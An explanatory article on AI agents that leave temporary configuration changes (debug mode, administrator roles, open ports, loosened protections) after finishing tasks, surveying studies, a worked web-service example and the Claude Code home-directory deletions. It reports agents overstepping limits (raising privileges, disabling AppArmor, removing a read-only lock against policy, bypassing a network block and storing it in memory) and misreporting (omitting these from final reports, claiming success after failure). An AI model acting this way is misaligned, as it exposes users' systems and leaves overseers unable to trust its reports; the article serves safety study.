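# AI agents that leave temporary configuration changes in place after finishing a task

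## What a leftover change is and how an agent comes to leave one

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act on a computer, developers place it inside a program that runs commands for it, and the two together make an agent. The software developer Simon Willison defines a large language model (LLM) agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool can be anything the surrounding program can carry out, such as a shell command, a file edit or a request to a cloud provider.

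Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The program sends the user's request to the model, which replies with either a message for the user or a request for a tool call. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the output to the text so far and queries the model again. This can repeat hundreds of times, until the model stops requesting tools and writes a closing message, which ends the run. By then the tools may have changed the machine in several places, but the loop as Bolin describes it has no step that compares the machine's final state with its initial state.

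Those alterations are made in the agent's environment, outside the conversation. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, distinguish this environment (the files, processes and services that the agent acts on) from the model's working context (the text that the program feeds to it). They note that deleting turns from the context does not reverse a file write. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, describe how most agents also reset after a task and lose whatever they learned during it. A firewall rule that the agent added during the task stays in place after this reset.

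### Definitions and an example

The *starting state* is the settings, permissions and running processes as they were when the agent received the task. The *requested result* is the set of changes the user wanted. A *temporary change* is one that the agent makes only to do the task and that the user did not ask for. A *leftover change* is a temporary change that is still in force after the agent has stopped working. *Clean-up* means undoing the temporary changes while keeping the requested result.

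Suppose a company's web service starts returning errors on its orders page, and an engineer asks an agent to fix it. The error page lacks useful detail, so the agent sets `DEBUG=true` to get a full trace. The agent runs on a different machine from the database, so it opens the database port to the internet to connect. When a repair script fails with a permission error, the agent gives an administrator role to the service account, which both the script and the web service run under. It then finds the bug, a query that still uses a column's old name, corrects it and runs the tests, which pass. The agent closes the port and reports that the orders page works again, but it leaves debug mode on and the administrator role in place.

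| Item | Starting state | During the task | After the agent stops | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders query | Old column name | Corrected | Corrected | Requested result |
| Debug mode | Off | On | On | Leftover change |
| Database port | Closed to the internet | Open | Closed | Temporary change, undone |
| Service account | Ordinary role | Administrator | Administrator | Leftover change |

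A leftover change differs from an unauthorised one, because permission to make a change does not determine how long it may stay. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests agents on email, calendar and ticket tasks, takes all the writes an agent made during a run, subtracts those the user authorised (plus a few for bookkeeping), and calls the rest "collateral damage". By that definition, opening the port would count against the agent if the engineer had not authorised it, even though the agent closed it again. Debug mode could still be on next month and would not count if the engineer had approved turning it on.

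Restoring the starting state can also be hard. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which classifies agent actions by how reversible they are, sets three conditions for exact restoration. Somebody must have a full record of the earlier state, the agent must already have the authority to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state. For debug mode, the record must show whether the old file contained `DEBUG=false` or no such line at all. The order of steps affects the agent's authority, since an agent that removes the administrator role first may no longer be able to edit the other settings. If a stranger copied the customer table while the port was open, closing the port restores the setting but doesn't undo the copying.

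### What the four kinds of change expose

Agents tend to make such changes when an ordinary fault blocks their work. Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Meltdowns*, ran agents in containers that simulated everyday faults, such as a missing file or a refused permission, with no attacker involved. In the runs with OpenAI's GPT-5, they counted 66 cases in which an agent raised its own privileges, 95 in which it weakened transport security (the protection on network connections) and 13 in which it altered access controls.

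An extra privilege increases the damage from whatever goes wrong later, although it doesn't let anyone in by itself. An intruder who takes over the orders page now has administrator access, and so does the next agent that uses the same account and mistypes a path.

Web frameworks in debug mode commonly print source code, variable values and parts of the configuration on the error page, where any visitor who triggers an error can read them. In the example, the two leftover changes make each other worse because a debug page might reveal the credentials of the service account, which has administrator rights.

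Network openings are the most direct of the four. A database port open to the internet accepts connection attempts from anyone, and automated scanners constantly look for such ports.

The last kind, relaxed settings, covers any protection that an agent loosens because it was in the way, such as file permissions, certificate checks or rate limits. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a set of server-repair tasks, reports two cases in which agents turned off AppArmor, a Linux feature that confines what each program may do, across a seven-node storage cluster, although only one AppArmor profile was causing the trouble. A relaxed setting is easy to overlook because nothing looks broken, and programs may even run better without the restriction. How long it lasts depends largely on where the agent puts it. A flag that skips the certificate check on one download lasts only for that command,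 while the same option in a configuration file applies to every later download.

Agents can also leave changes in less expected places than configuration files. In a pilot run by Jha and colleagues, an agent that could not fetch a file worked out that the network was blocking certain sites, found a way around the block, and saved working instructions for the bypass in its persistent memory, where later agents would read them. Its final report mentioned the bypass but not the memory entry.

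### Why the length of time matters

Suppose the agent had also forgotten to close the port, which it needed for 20 minutes. If nobody notices for 90 days, the port stays open 6,480 times as long as needed.

To turn time into risk, assume that successful attacks arrive at a constant average rate *h* per day. Cut the exposure time *T* into *n* short slices. The chance of getting through one slice unharmed is about 1 − *hT*/*n*, and the chance of getting through all of them is that number multiplied by itself *n* times, which approaches exp(−*hT*) as the slices shrink. The chance of at least one compromise is then

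P = 1 − exp(−*hT*)

Suppose *h* is 0.001 a day, a rate invented only to show the arithmetic. If *T* is 20 minutes, *hT* ≈ 0.000014 and the chance is about 0.0014%. If *T* is 90 days, *hT* = 0.09 and the chance is about 8.6%. At ten times the rate, the chances are about 0.014% and 59%.

A real rate would depend on the database and its password, and it would jump if somebody published a new flaw in the software during those 90 days. But as long as *hT* is small, P is nearly equal to *hT*, so the risk grows almost in proportion to the time, whatever the rate. The same formula applies to the administrator role, but there *h* is the rate at which somebody gains control of the service account. The role determines how much damage that person can do.

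### Five possible causes

There are at least five reasons why an agent might finish the job and leave a change behind. These are hypotheses, and they call for different remedies.

1. The success test checks only the goal.
2. The record of the change drops out of the model's working context.
3. The run ends early, through a crash, a timeout or a handover.
4. The agent takes the change to be part of the fix.
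5. The agent knows that the setting is still on but does not count exposure as harm.

Agents probably leave changes behind because their tests of success don't detect them. In the example, the tests cover the orders page and pass just as well with debug mode on. Gao and colleagues, whose agents did far worse on clean-up than on repairs, attribute the failures to agents stopping at a visible sign of success without checking what else they still have to do. (People make a similar mistake, called a post-completion error in psychology, when they forget a step that comes after the main goal.) *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that in 52 of the 170 cases it classifies, an agent's repair passed the study's verification checks but introduced a security hole.

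Better tests are possible, even though nobody can list every side effect in advance. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) makes that point about scoring rubrics and argues for a separate pass over the whole run to look for unrequested actions. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) avoids the need for a list by comparing the final state of the database with a reference state for each of its 507 business tasks. A duplicate record or a change to an unrelated object therefore counts as a failure. A similar comparison that covered the web service's settings would catch `DEBUG=true` even if no test author had thought about debug mode.

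An experiment could check this by giving the agent a test that compares settings with the starting state, while changing nothing else. If the agent now restores debug mode and the role, the goal-only test probably caused it to leave them changed. But a failing test would also remind an agent that had forgotten, so the sessions need to be short enough that nothing has dropped out of the context.

### When the record drops out of the context

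Every model has a context window, which limits how much text it can take in at once, and a long run exceeds that limit. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the program replaces the older part of the conversation with something shorter, generally a summary that the model writes. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, finds that Aider, OpenHands, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI all summarise once the text passes a certain length, but that only Gemini CLI checks the summary.

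*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains why compaction loses information. The agent summarizes its context before it knows what it will need later, and each new summary starts from the previous one, so repeated compaction can only discard more.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how many instructions are lost when an agent's conversation is summarised. In one benchmark, the agent had to rebuild a command-line program under three rules: no copying of the original, no internet access, and an implementation of its own. The first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules on average, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the prompt for the summary asked for constraints. Omissions ranged from 0.51 rules per summary for Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost 6.2% of what users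 had said about features to build and 35.9% of what they had said about how to work. Salle and colleagues favour the explanation that an agent can recover what it is building by re-reading its own files, whereas an instruction about how to work exists only in the conversation.

Only part of a temporary change is on disk. The agent can reread the setting `DEBUG=true` at any time, but the file does not show that debug mode used to be off, that the agent turned it on, or that the agent meant to turn it off again. Those facts were in the conversation, so the setting looks like any other to an agent that opens the file after compaction.

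*Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) describes a real session in which an agent lost an intention of this sort. The agent had worked out how to do exactly what the user wanted, but its context was compacted before it had built anything. Afterwards it built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the earlier approach was impossible. It had stated its decision only in its reasoning text, which the default summariser in Pi, the program it ran in, does not receive. An agent that intends to turn debug mode off later could easily state that only in its reasoning text too.

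Their method can also test whether a lost record causes leftover changes. They froze the session just before compaction and ran it forward 35 times with each of three compaction methods and 15 times with none. The agent kept to its plan in all 15 runs without compaction. For the web service, a tester could copy the session after the agent has changed the settings, then continue it with and without compaction. If the leftover changes appear only in the compacted copies, the lost record is the cause.

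Another test is to put the lost text back. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and to do nothing until told. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted mail in 30, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. Even with the instruction restated after compaction, the agent deleted mail in 13 sessions, so the missing text explains much of the behaviour, but not all of it. These studies concern instructions and plans, but it is fairly safe to infer that a note about a temporary setting would fare equally badly.

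### Runs that stop before clean-up

An agent that saves clean-up for the end may run out of time before doing it. Gao and colleagues typically allowed 30 minutes per attempt and then froze the machine as it was. An agent may understand the problem by then and still not have fixed it. *From Trace to Fix* (Huang and Lim, 2026) describes a database repair of 97 tool calls in which opening the database deleted a log file that held six missing records. The agent rebuilt the log, destroyed it again the same way, eventually explained the mechanism correctly, and ran out of time.

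A crash can also cause an agent to leave a change behind, in a less obvious way. Many systems save an agent's progress at intervals so that it can resume, but *Safe to Resume?* (2026) shows that the saved copy may not cover everything the agent has touched. Suppose the program crashes just after the agent opens the port, then restores the agent to a point just before. The firewall belongs to the cloud provider and isn't restored with the agent, so the port stays open, and the resumed agent has no memory of opening it. The port can also stay open after a handover to another agent or a person if the notes don't mention it.

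This cause is easy to see in the log, which will either have no closing message or contain a restart or handover partway through. A longer time limit should also prevent the leftover changes. In the web-service example, the agent wrote its report normally, which rules out a timeout.

### Changes that the agent keeps on purpose

The agent may also believe that a change is part of the requested result. It could easily believe this about the administrator role, because the repair script failed before the agent granted the role and succeeded afterwards. An agent that works by trial and error often changes several things before the tests pass, and may not know which of them were necessary.

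*Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that can settle the question, designed to catch malicious instruction files that trick coding agents into requesting permissions they do not need. It runs a task with a permission and again without it, and if the results pass the functional tests both times, the permission was unnecessary for that task. Here, someone would withdraw the administrator role and rerun the orders tests. If they still pass, the role was not part of the fix, as far as those tests can show. The agent's report is a further clue, because an agent that mistakenly believes the role was part of the fix will list it among its repairs and defend it when someone asks for clean-up.

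Asking an agent to clean up may not be enough. In *RepoClean* (2026), agents explicitly told to remove obsolete code from software projects still misjudged what to keep. One agent deleted an interface that the program needed, then wrote a test to confirm that the interface was gone. That test passed, but the program's existing tests failed.

The remaining possibility is that the agent has kept track of debug mode being on but does not judge it to be a problem. The service works, no error appears, and any harm would come later and depend on what a stranger does. On a developer's laptop, that judgement would be right. If this explanation is correct, the agent should name the setting correctly when asked, agree that the fix does not need it, and turn it off without trouble. Its behaviour should also change if a sentence in the prompt describes who can reach the server, even without a new test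 or a reminder of the setting. Failure to mention the change in the final report is weaker evidence. Jha and colleagues found that agents left out 41% of the more serious unsafe acts they had successfully carried out, but an agent may omit a change because it judged it trivial or because it no longer has any record of it.

Several causes can operate in one run. *T1* (2026), a report on training agents for long command-line tasks, describes a fault that made 98.3% of attempts at a full summary fail. The agents lost most of their history and repeated work they had already finished. The average run grew from 22 turns to 30, and more runs hit their time limits. Someone reading the log of such a run could easily see the timeout but miss the lost history that led to it. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) sorted failed runs into seven overlapping categories and found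 that human readers agreed with one another only moderately (0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). That is a reason to prefer experiments that change one condition at a time over guessing from logs.

The web-service agent's leftover changes might also need more than one explanation. The agent closed the port, so it did some clean-up, and a goal-only test can't fully explain what it left. Debug mode was the first thing it changed, so that change was the most likely to have been lost in a compaction. The role was the last change, and the agent may have left it in place because it made the script run.

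## What studies of agent runs show about leftover changes

No published study appears to have measured how often agents leave behind temporary changes to server settings, permissions, ports or processes, so nobody can yet say how often an agent that repairs a web service also leaves debug mode on. A researcher could measure this by recording a machine's starting state, letting an agent finish its task, and listing every difference that is not part of the requested result. In their survey of agents that keep state between tasks, Ding and colleagues also found almost no work on retiring an access token once its authority has lapsed, or on undoing an agent's changes once the permission for them has ended.

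Several studies measure something close, though, and the closest of them concerns phones.

### Temporary settings on a simulated phone

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested whether agents meet requirements that users expect but don't state. Each of its 205 scenarios uses a text file to describe an iPhone's apps, current settings and available actions. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, simulates the phone and carries out each action as the file prescribes. The agent receives the user's request, works for up to 50 steps and signals that it has finished. Another model then checks the agent's actions and the phone's final state against a list of pass conditions.

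In one scenario, the user asks for less motion on the screen during a video-editing session, which the calendar shows ending in two hours. Agents turned on Reduce Motion, which affects the whole phone, and did not schedule it to turn off. In another, the user wants fewer distractions while reading, and the phone is playing ocean sounds. Agents switched the sounds off and did not switch them back on. Where the wording of a request implied a time limit, agents made no plan to reverse the change in 64% of cases, across ten models. In scenarios that involved temporary changes, they failed to restore the user's earlier setting in 58% of cases, across seven models.

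Both figures are probably too high to serve as general rates. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter took them from an analysis of 156 runs in which the agent met some but not all of the pass conditions, which excludes every fully successful run. They also kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed. The models date from early 2026 or earlier, and the best, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of the scenarios.

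The phone cases also differ from the web-service example because the user wanted the change and only implied when it should end. The agent had to infer an end time from a phrase like "while I read", and sometimes had to arrange for something to happen after it had stopped working. Restoring the setting ought to be easier for an agent that turns on debug mode for its own convenience, since it knows why it did so and can turn it off before it stops. On the other hand, the phone tasks were small (the one run that the paper prints in full took eight steps), so the agents probably had not lost the record of what they had changed, and evidently agents can miss a restoration without any compaction.

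### Clean-up after server repairs

*InfraBench*, the set of server-repair tasks that the previous section drew on, provides the only large count of clean-up checks on real servers. Gao and colleagues ran each of 18 combinations of agent program and model three times on each of 12 tasks. The agents passed 91.5% of checks on the repair itself (1,276 of 1,395), 80.9% of checks that the repair would last, for instance through a restart (131 of 162), and 38.9% of clean-up checks (189 of 486).

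All 486 clean-up checks come from two tasks. In the first, a rebuilt data server's identity no longer matches its record in a central registry. The agent has to reconcile the two and then remove a marker showing that the incident is still open. The marker was gone after only one of 54 attempts. In the second, a job scheduler's settings have drifted, and the checks cover stray packaging files and out-of-date limits. Those checks passed 188 out of 432 times (44%).

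This is only indirect evidence about temporary changes, because the incident marker and the drifted limits were there before the agent started. The agents failed to finish someone else's cleanup rather than their own. Gao and colleagues also hid the checks from the agents, and an agent that doesn't know about the marker has less reason to remove it than to remove a role it recently granted.

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) looked more directly at what else an agent had changed. Each of its 20 tasks starts a complete application, such as a workplace chat service or an online shop, on Kubernetes, a system that runs software as cooperating containers. The benchmark then injects a fault, and the agent has an hour to repair it while simulated users keep using the application.

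A trial then passes only if two sets of checks succeed. The outcome gate checks whether users are getting good service by measuring error rates, delays and the share of successful requests over a three-minute period after the agent stops. The safety gate checks the state of the system. It restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair holds, and it checks that protected data and safeguards are intact and that the agent made only changes the task allowed. An agent therefore fails if it gets the service running by granting an overly broad permission. In the web-service example, a gate like this would fail the agent because of the administrator role, even though the orders page works.

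Fu and colleagues ran ten models at several levels of reasoning effort, for 3,000 trials in all. The best configuration passed 64.3% of the time. Averaged over effort levels, GPT-6 Astra passed 59% and Claude Opus 5.5 54%, while Grok 4.7 and Muse Spark 1.3 each passed 26%. In 448 of the failures, the agent had changed a setting that the task did not permit. Such a change fails a trial by itself, so the 448 amount to about 15% of all trials. For 439 of them there is a record of which setting it was:

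| What the agent changed | Trials |
|---|---|
| A setting in a different subsystem from the fault | 261 |
| A neighbouring setting in the right subsystem | 70 |
| The right setting, but past its allowed limit | 57 |
| A protected setting of the database server | 51 |

This is the closest thing to a count of unwanted settings after a repair, and it comes from recent models on realistic systems. But it mixes two kinds of mistake. Some agents will have misdiagnosed the fault and changed a setting to fix it, as with the 57 that moved the right setting too far. Others may have loosened something to investigate and then left it that way. The 261 changes in unrelated subsystems could be either kind. To separate them, somebody would have to read the reason the agent gave when it made each change.

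Fu and colleagues also compared trials in which the agent had carried out every action in the reference solution. The pass rate was 69.6% when the agent changed nothing more and 53.0% when it made further changes. Some agents undid their own fixes. In 145 trials the agent moved a maintenance window to another unsafe time, and in 38 it corrected the size of a connection pool and then raised it past the limit. The comparison doesn't prove that extra changes cause failure, since an agent is more likely to keep working when the service still looks unhealthy. But cleaning up also means making changes after the fix, so telling an agent to clean up may do harm if it can't distinguish the fix from its other changes.

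### Effects that survive a failed attempt

Some leftovers come from abandoned attempts. Suppose an agent writes a short program that adds an item to a shopping cart, creates a delivery address and places an order, and the program fails when placing the order. The item and the address are already in the database. The agent sees an error, rewrites the program and runs it again from the start, so there may now be two addresses.

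In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) measured how often this sort of recovery does harm, using recorded runs from AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps for testing agents that write code. In 13,988 runs, they found 1,897 blocks of code that failed after at least one write. The agent issued the same writes again in 70.6% of them. After a small correction to their detector, they had 1,917 candidate episodes. They randomly sampled 100 from models released before 2025 and 100 from newer models.

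Because AppWorld runs are repeatable, Trofimov and Novikov could replay each episode and copy the database before the failed block, just after it, and at the end of the run. They compared the first two copies to see whether the failed block had changed anything, and the last two to see what the agent did next. Two language models judged whether the task allowed these later actions, and a human author reviewed their disagreements and all the harmful cases.

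| Model released | Candidate episodes | Sampled | Partial execution confirmed, outcome known | Harmful recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1,403 | 100 | 61 | 18 |
| 2025–2026 | 514 | 100 | 82 | 12 |
| Total | 1,917 | 200 | 143 | 30 |

The weighted estimate is about 314 harmful recoveries among 1,277 confirmed partial executions, or 24.6% (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%). Weighting is needed because older models supplied nearly three-quarters of the candidates but only half of the sample. Each sampled episode from an older model therefore counts for about 14 candidates, and each from a newer model for about five. The unweighted share is 30 of 143, or 21%.

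Twenty of the 30 harmful recoveries duplicated something. Six made a new mistake, such as ordering a product the user had not asked for, and four destroyed existing data. In a typical destructive case, the agent repeated an earlier call to add a product but used an option that empties the cart first, which removed items that had been there before the run began. In all 30 cases, the violation was still in the database at the end of the run.

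A quarter is high, but that rate applies only after a block of code has failed partway, which is fairly uncommon. Nearly all the confirmed cases involve the shopping app, and only nine of the 200 sampled episodes used models from 2026. The newer group did better (14.6% against 29.5%), but one small model, gpt-oss-20b, supplied most of that group, so the improvement may not be a trend. Trofimov and Novikov also caution that some of the wrong orders could be planning errors that would have happened without the failure.

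None of the harm consists of a setting left on, but the same mechanism could easily leave one on. A repair script might grant the administrator role and fail on its next line, and the agent might then write a different script that doesn't need the role. The role would stay granted after the agent had dropped the first attempt. Trofimov and Novikov tried a rule that flags repeated calls, and it caught 75% of the duplications but only 41% of all the harm, since a deletion or a wrong order needs to happen only once to do harm. The rule would also miss a role granted once, so a monitor would need to compare the state of the system with the task.

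### What the final report leaves out

A person might still catch a leftover change if the agent's closing message mentions it. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how well agents report a different unwanted effect, an action that happened twice. The test bed simulates six services, including billing, email and software deployment, and makes some requests go wrong in realistic ways. For example, a payment request might time out even though the payment went through, so an agent that tries again charges the customer twice. A ledger hidden from the agent records every effect.

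Li ran nine models: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and MAI-Code-1.1 Flash. In 1,279 episodes of the main experiment, at least one action happened twice. The agent marked the task as completed in 90% of these episodes, and in 80% of them it also listed nothing as uncertain, although the report form had a place for that.

The agents are more to blame for duplicates in some kinds of fault than in others. When a request had gone through and only the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models produced a duplicate in 0.5% of episodes, because they checked before trying again. When the original request was still in progress, the check found nothing, and they produced duplicates in 56% of episodes. In a third kind of fault, the service carries out one request twice and returns an ordinary success message, so the agent has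 no sign that anything is wrong. Duplicates followed in 74% of those episodes.

Many of these misleading reports were therefore honest mistakes about events the agent couldn't see. An agent that turned on debug mode is better able to report the change, because it gave the command itself and saw that it worked. The share of agents that would fail to mention a leftover setting might therefore be lower than 90%. Still, the 90% figure shows that a report of completion is poor evidence that nothing unwanted remains.

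Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied agents that report success after failing the task altogether. In 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, agents failed 1,730 times. They claimed success in 45% of the airline failures and 47% of the retail failures, but in only 3% of the telecom failures. This may be because the simulated customer in the telecom tasks can also inspect and change the system, though Advani notes that one such domain isn't enough to establish the cause. On AppWorld, agents from four older model families claimed success in 75.8% of the failures in which they reported a status.

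Advani also tested whether other language models could catch the false claims by reading the record of each run. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none of these judges scored above 0.65 on the customer-service runs, even when given the full task specification. They tended to accept confident closing language as proof. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83.

All of these runs failed at the task, whereas a leftover change usually follows a success. The web-service agent's statement that the orders page works again is true. A judge that caught every false claim would still pass the report, because the problem is what it omits.

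*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) includes, among its worked examples, an observed run very close to the behaviour covered here. An agent was reorganising a large body of code when an edit failed because the file was read-only. The agent had the project's instructions in its context, including a policy on protected files. It correctly identified the lock, removed it and made its edits. It did not mention the unlocking in its final report, so the developer could not learn from the report which files were still protected. In another example, an agent met the same kind of block, told the developer about it and left the decision to them. These examples are illustrations and don't show how often either behaviour occurs.

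### Permissions and processes that outlast their use

The exposure from leftover permissions depends on the system that grants them as well as on the agent. In *CreepScope*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculate how much exposure each way of granting permissions produces. At each step, they count one unit for every permission that is still usable but that the task no longer needs. For example, an agent might read a file, change a configuration and send a message, with each step needing its own permission. If nobody withdraws any permissions, the read permission is unneeded at the second step, and the read and configuration permissions are both unneeded at the third, for a total of three units.

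In general, a job of *T* steps has *t* − 1 stale permissions at step *t*, and the total is

1 + 2 + … + (*T* − 1) = *T*(*T* − 1)/2

A four-step job gives 6 units and a seven-step job gives 21. The total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, because a longer job collects more permissions and keeps the early ones for longer.

Yu and colleagues applied the count to 12 scripted jobs of four to seven steps, under four policies. The first gives the agent every permission in its domain, the second gives it everything the task will need at the start, and the third grants each permission when the agent first needs it. None of these three withdraws permissions, and each averaged 13 stale units. Granting permissions later reduced other kinds of excess but not stale units. When the job ended, an average of 5.5 permissions that the task had once needed were still usable. The fourth policy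 withdraws each permission after its step and left none usable.

They then had a small model, Qwen2 7B, run a simulated email task in which a delivery receipt contained a planted instruction to send a second message to an outsider. Under the three policies that never withdraw permissions, the second message was sent in all nine runs. Under the fourth, which does withdraw them, it was sent in none of three runs, and the legitimate task still finished every time. But the fourth policy relied on a list, given in advance, of exactly what each step needed, which no real system has. And because the policies were fixed in advance, the experiment can't show how often an agent would give up a permission if the choice were left to it.

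Withdrawing a permission also has to take effect in the software. *CoSec* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in simulated communities, such as a workplace group, where people join, leave and change roles while the agent keeps its memory and files. In 96 of the 208 scenarios, the community changes before the test, for example when a member is removed or two groups stop sharing data, and the agent is notified. Chen and colleagues ran 13 combinations of agent program and model. In 19.4% of the 795 failures they classified after such a change, the agent had acted on a withdrawn permission.

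Unlike in the web-service case, somebody did end the permission here, but the agent carried on anyway. It could do this because only the rules had changed, and it still had access to the protected information. The scenarios also include deliberate attacks, such as false claims of authority planted in the agent's memory, so the 19.4% measures failures under pressure, not how often agents leave permissions in place. Still, logging that the administrator role "has ended" would do little if the service account still had that role.

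Studies have paid even less attention to running processes. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares command-line agents with operating systems, reports that when someone resumes a session, the agent's scheduled tasks persist but the session's permission mode does not. The agent programs' commands for listing and stopping such tasks are unreliable, so even an agent that remembers to stop a background job may fail. A leftover task may be harmless, and in the paper's test the scheduled task did not fire when the agent ran without an interactive screen.

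Older counts of risky acts don't measure leftover changes, because they record what an agent did but not how long the effect lasted. For example, Jha and colleagues' study of faults has a category for privilege escalation that includes `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights. Those rights normally end when the command does. The category excludes changes to file permissions, which stay until somebody reverses them.

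### An incident in which the first clean-up missed most of the residue

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent in everyday use that exceeded its authority after reading routine content not written as an attack. The results included a globally installed package of Google Workspace tools, 107 new directories of agent skills (folders of instructions that an agent can load), and a damaged index file that no longer listed the 17 original skills.

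Within eighteen hours of the incident, a second agent responsible for oversight had removed the package, sent the first agent a formal correction and added a zero-tolerance policy on system modifications, which the first agent acknowledged. This first clean-up left the 107 directories in place and the index broken. Nobody noticed until a full review three days after the incident, when the directories were removed and the index was rebuilt.

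The agent had not meant these changes to be temporary, so they were unauthorised rather than forgotten. The case is still useful because it shows how a clean-up can fail. The oversight agent dealt with the package, the obvious thing to remove, but missed what had come with it. Comparing the system with its starting state would have revealed 107 unfamiliar directories at once. Whatever effect the new policy had on the agent's later behaviour, it could not remove anything already on the disk.

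### Whether instructions make a difference

The simplest remedy would be to tell the agent in the prompt to restore whatever it changed. No experiment appears to have compared the number of leftover settings with and without such an instruction. The nearest test is again Li's. Every task in the main experiment ended with a sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once. Li removed that sentence for six models, kept everything else the same, and compared how often actions happened twice.

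| Type of fault | With the sentence | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can check whether the action went through | 12% | 22% |
| The first request is still in progress | 58% | 71% |
| The service carries out one request twice | 74% | 75% |

The sentence helped most where the agent could do something about the problem, and it helped weaker models more. On faults that a check could resolve, removing the sentence raised the rate of duplicate actions from 29% to 51% for the weaker models and from 4% to 7% for the strongest models. An agent can also restore a setting, so a similar sentence about clean-up may well help, particularly with weaker models. However, this is an inference from duplicate actions, and an agent needs to remember more to restore a setting than to avoid repeating a request.

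General advice did less. When Li added five sentences of guidance on reliability to the prompt, the share of episodes with a duplicate fell from 40% to 32% for MAI-Code-1.1 Flash but barely changed for the stronger models. Standing instructions, the files that developers keep in a project for agents to read, also seem to have modest effects. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an experiment of 288 runs by Khatri, in which such files changed the correctness of the agents' work by no more than roughly 10 to 15 percentage points either way. However, a file might improve clean-up without improving correctness, or the reverse. The agent that unlocked the read-only file had been given a written policy.

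Li also found a case where a safeguard made a strong model less careful. Software between the agent and the services sent the agent a message that it would check before any identical request went out again. In episodes where a request was still in progress, GPT-6 Sol then asked a human for help 3% of the time, down from 12%. Its duplicate rate in those episodes rose from 50% to 71%, because the software's check could not detect the pending request either. A developer who tells an agent that something else will clean up after it could have the same problem if the cleanup is incomplete.

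The largest improvement in Li's study came from changing the services. When every service accepted a unique key with each request and ignored a second request with the same key, agents used the keys in 98% of episodes without being told to. Duplicates fell from 28% to 4%.

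## The deleted home directory, when clean-up does the damage

An agent that removes the wrong thing during clean-up can do far more damage than a leftover change would. On 28 November 2025, a user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reported such a case as issue 12637 in the program's public bug tracker. The fullest account comes from Docker, a company that sells sandboxes for agents. Claude Code had created a directory named `~` by mistake and later tried to remove it with the command `rm -rf ~`. But `~` is also shorthand for the user's home directory, which holds documents, settings and keys, so the command deleted that instead.

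*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) lists the same issue in a survey of accidents with agents, but prints the command as `rm -rf *`. The list seems to have lost its tildes, since a command in a later case is also missing one. A bare `*` would have emptied the home directory only if the agent was already working there.

### How the shell read the command

The `rm` command deletes files. The option `-r` makes it delete directories and everything inside them, and `-f` stops it from asking for confirmation. Suppose the user is called anna and the agent is working in `/home/anna/shop`.

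1. The agent passes the text `rm -rf ~` to the shell, the program that interprets commands.
2. The shell splits the text into three words and finds that the last one is an unquoted `~`.
3. It replaces that word with the path of the home directory, `/home/anna`.
4. It starts `rm` with the arguments `-rf` and `/home/anna`.
5. `rm` deletes everything under `/home/anna` that the user has the right to delete.

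The shell replaces `~` with the home directory's path before `rm` runs, so `rm` can't detect that the agent meant something else. The stray directory could easily have been created because programs outside the shell don't make this replacement automatically. A Python program that creates a folder at `~/data` without expanding the path first will make a directory literally named `~`.

Quotation marks would have prevented the accident, and so would writing out more of the path:

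| Command, run in `/home/anna/shop` | What `rm` receives | What it deletes |
|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf ~` | `/home/anna` | The home directory |
| `rm -rf "~"` | `~` | The stray directory |
| `rm -rf ./~` | `./~` | The stray directory |
| `rm -rf /home/anna/shop/~` | `/home/anna/shop/~` | The stray directory |

Using `rmdir` would also have prevented the deletion, because it removes only empty directories and `rmdir ~` would have failed.

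Quoting depends on the agent getting it right every time. A path check doesn't, if the agent's program runs a short script like this one in place of `rm`:

```
target=$(realpath -- "$1")
case "$target" in
  "$project"/*) rm -rf -- "$target" ;;
  *) echo "Refused: $target is outside the project" ;;
esac
```

Here `$1` is the path after the shell has expanded it, and `$project` is `/home/anna/shop`. The script would have received `/home/anna`, found that it was not inside the project, and refused. A filter that checks the command before expansion gets only `~`.

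The check would also have stopped another accident, in December 2025. A user asked Claude Code to clean up an old project, and it ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three directories fitted the request, but the last argument was the user's home directory. Claude explained this afterwards in a message that Willison (2025) quotes. Docker reports that the user could not recover the files because the drive had erased the freed space.

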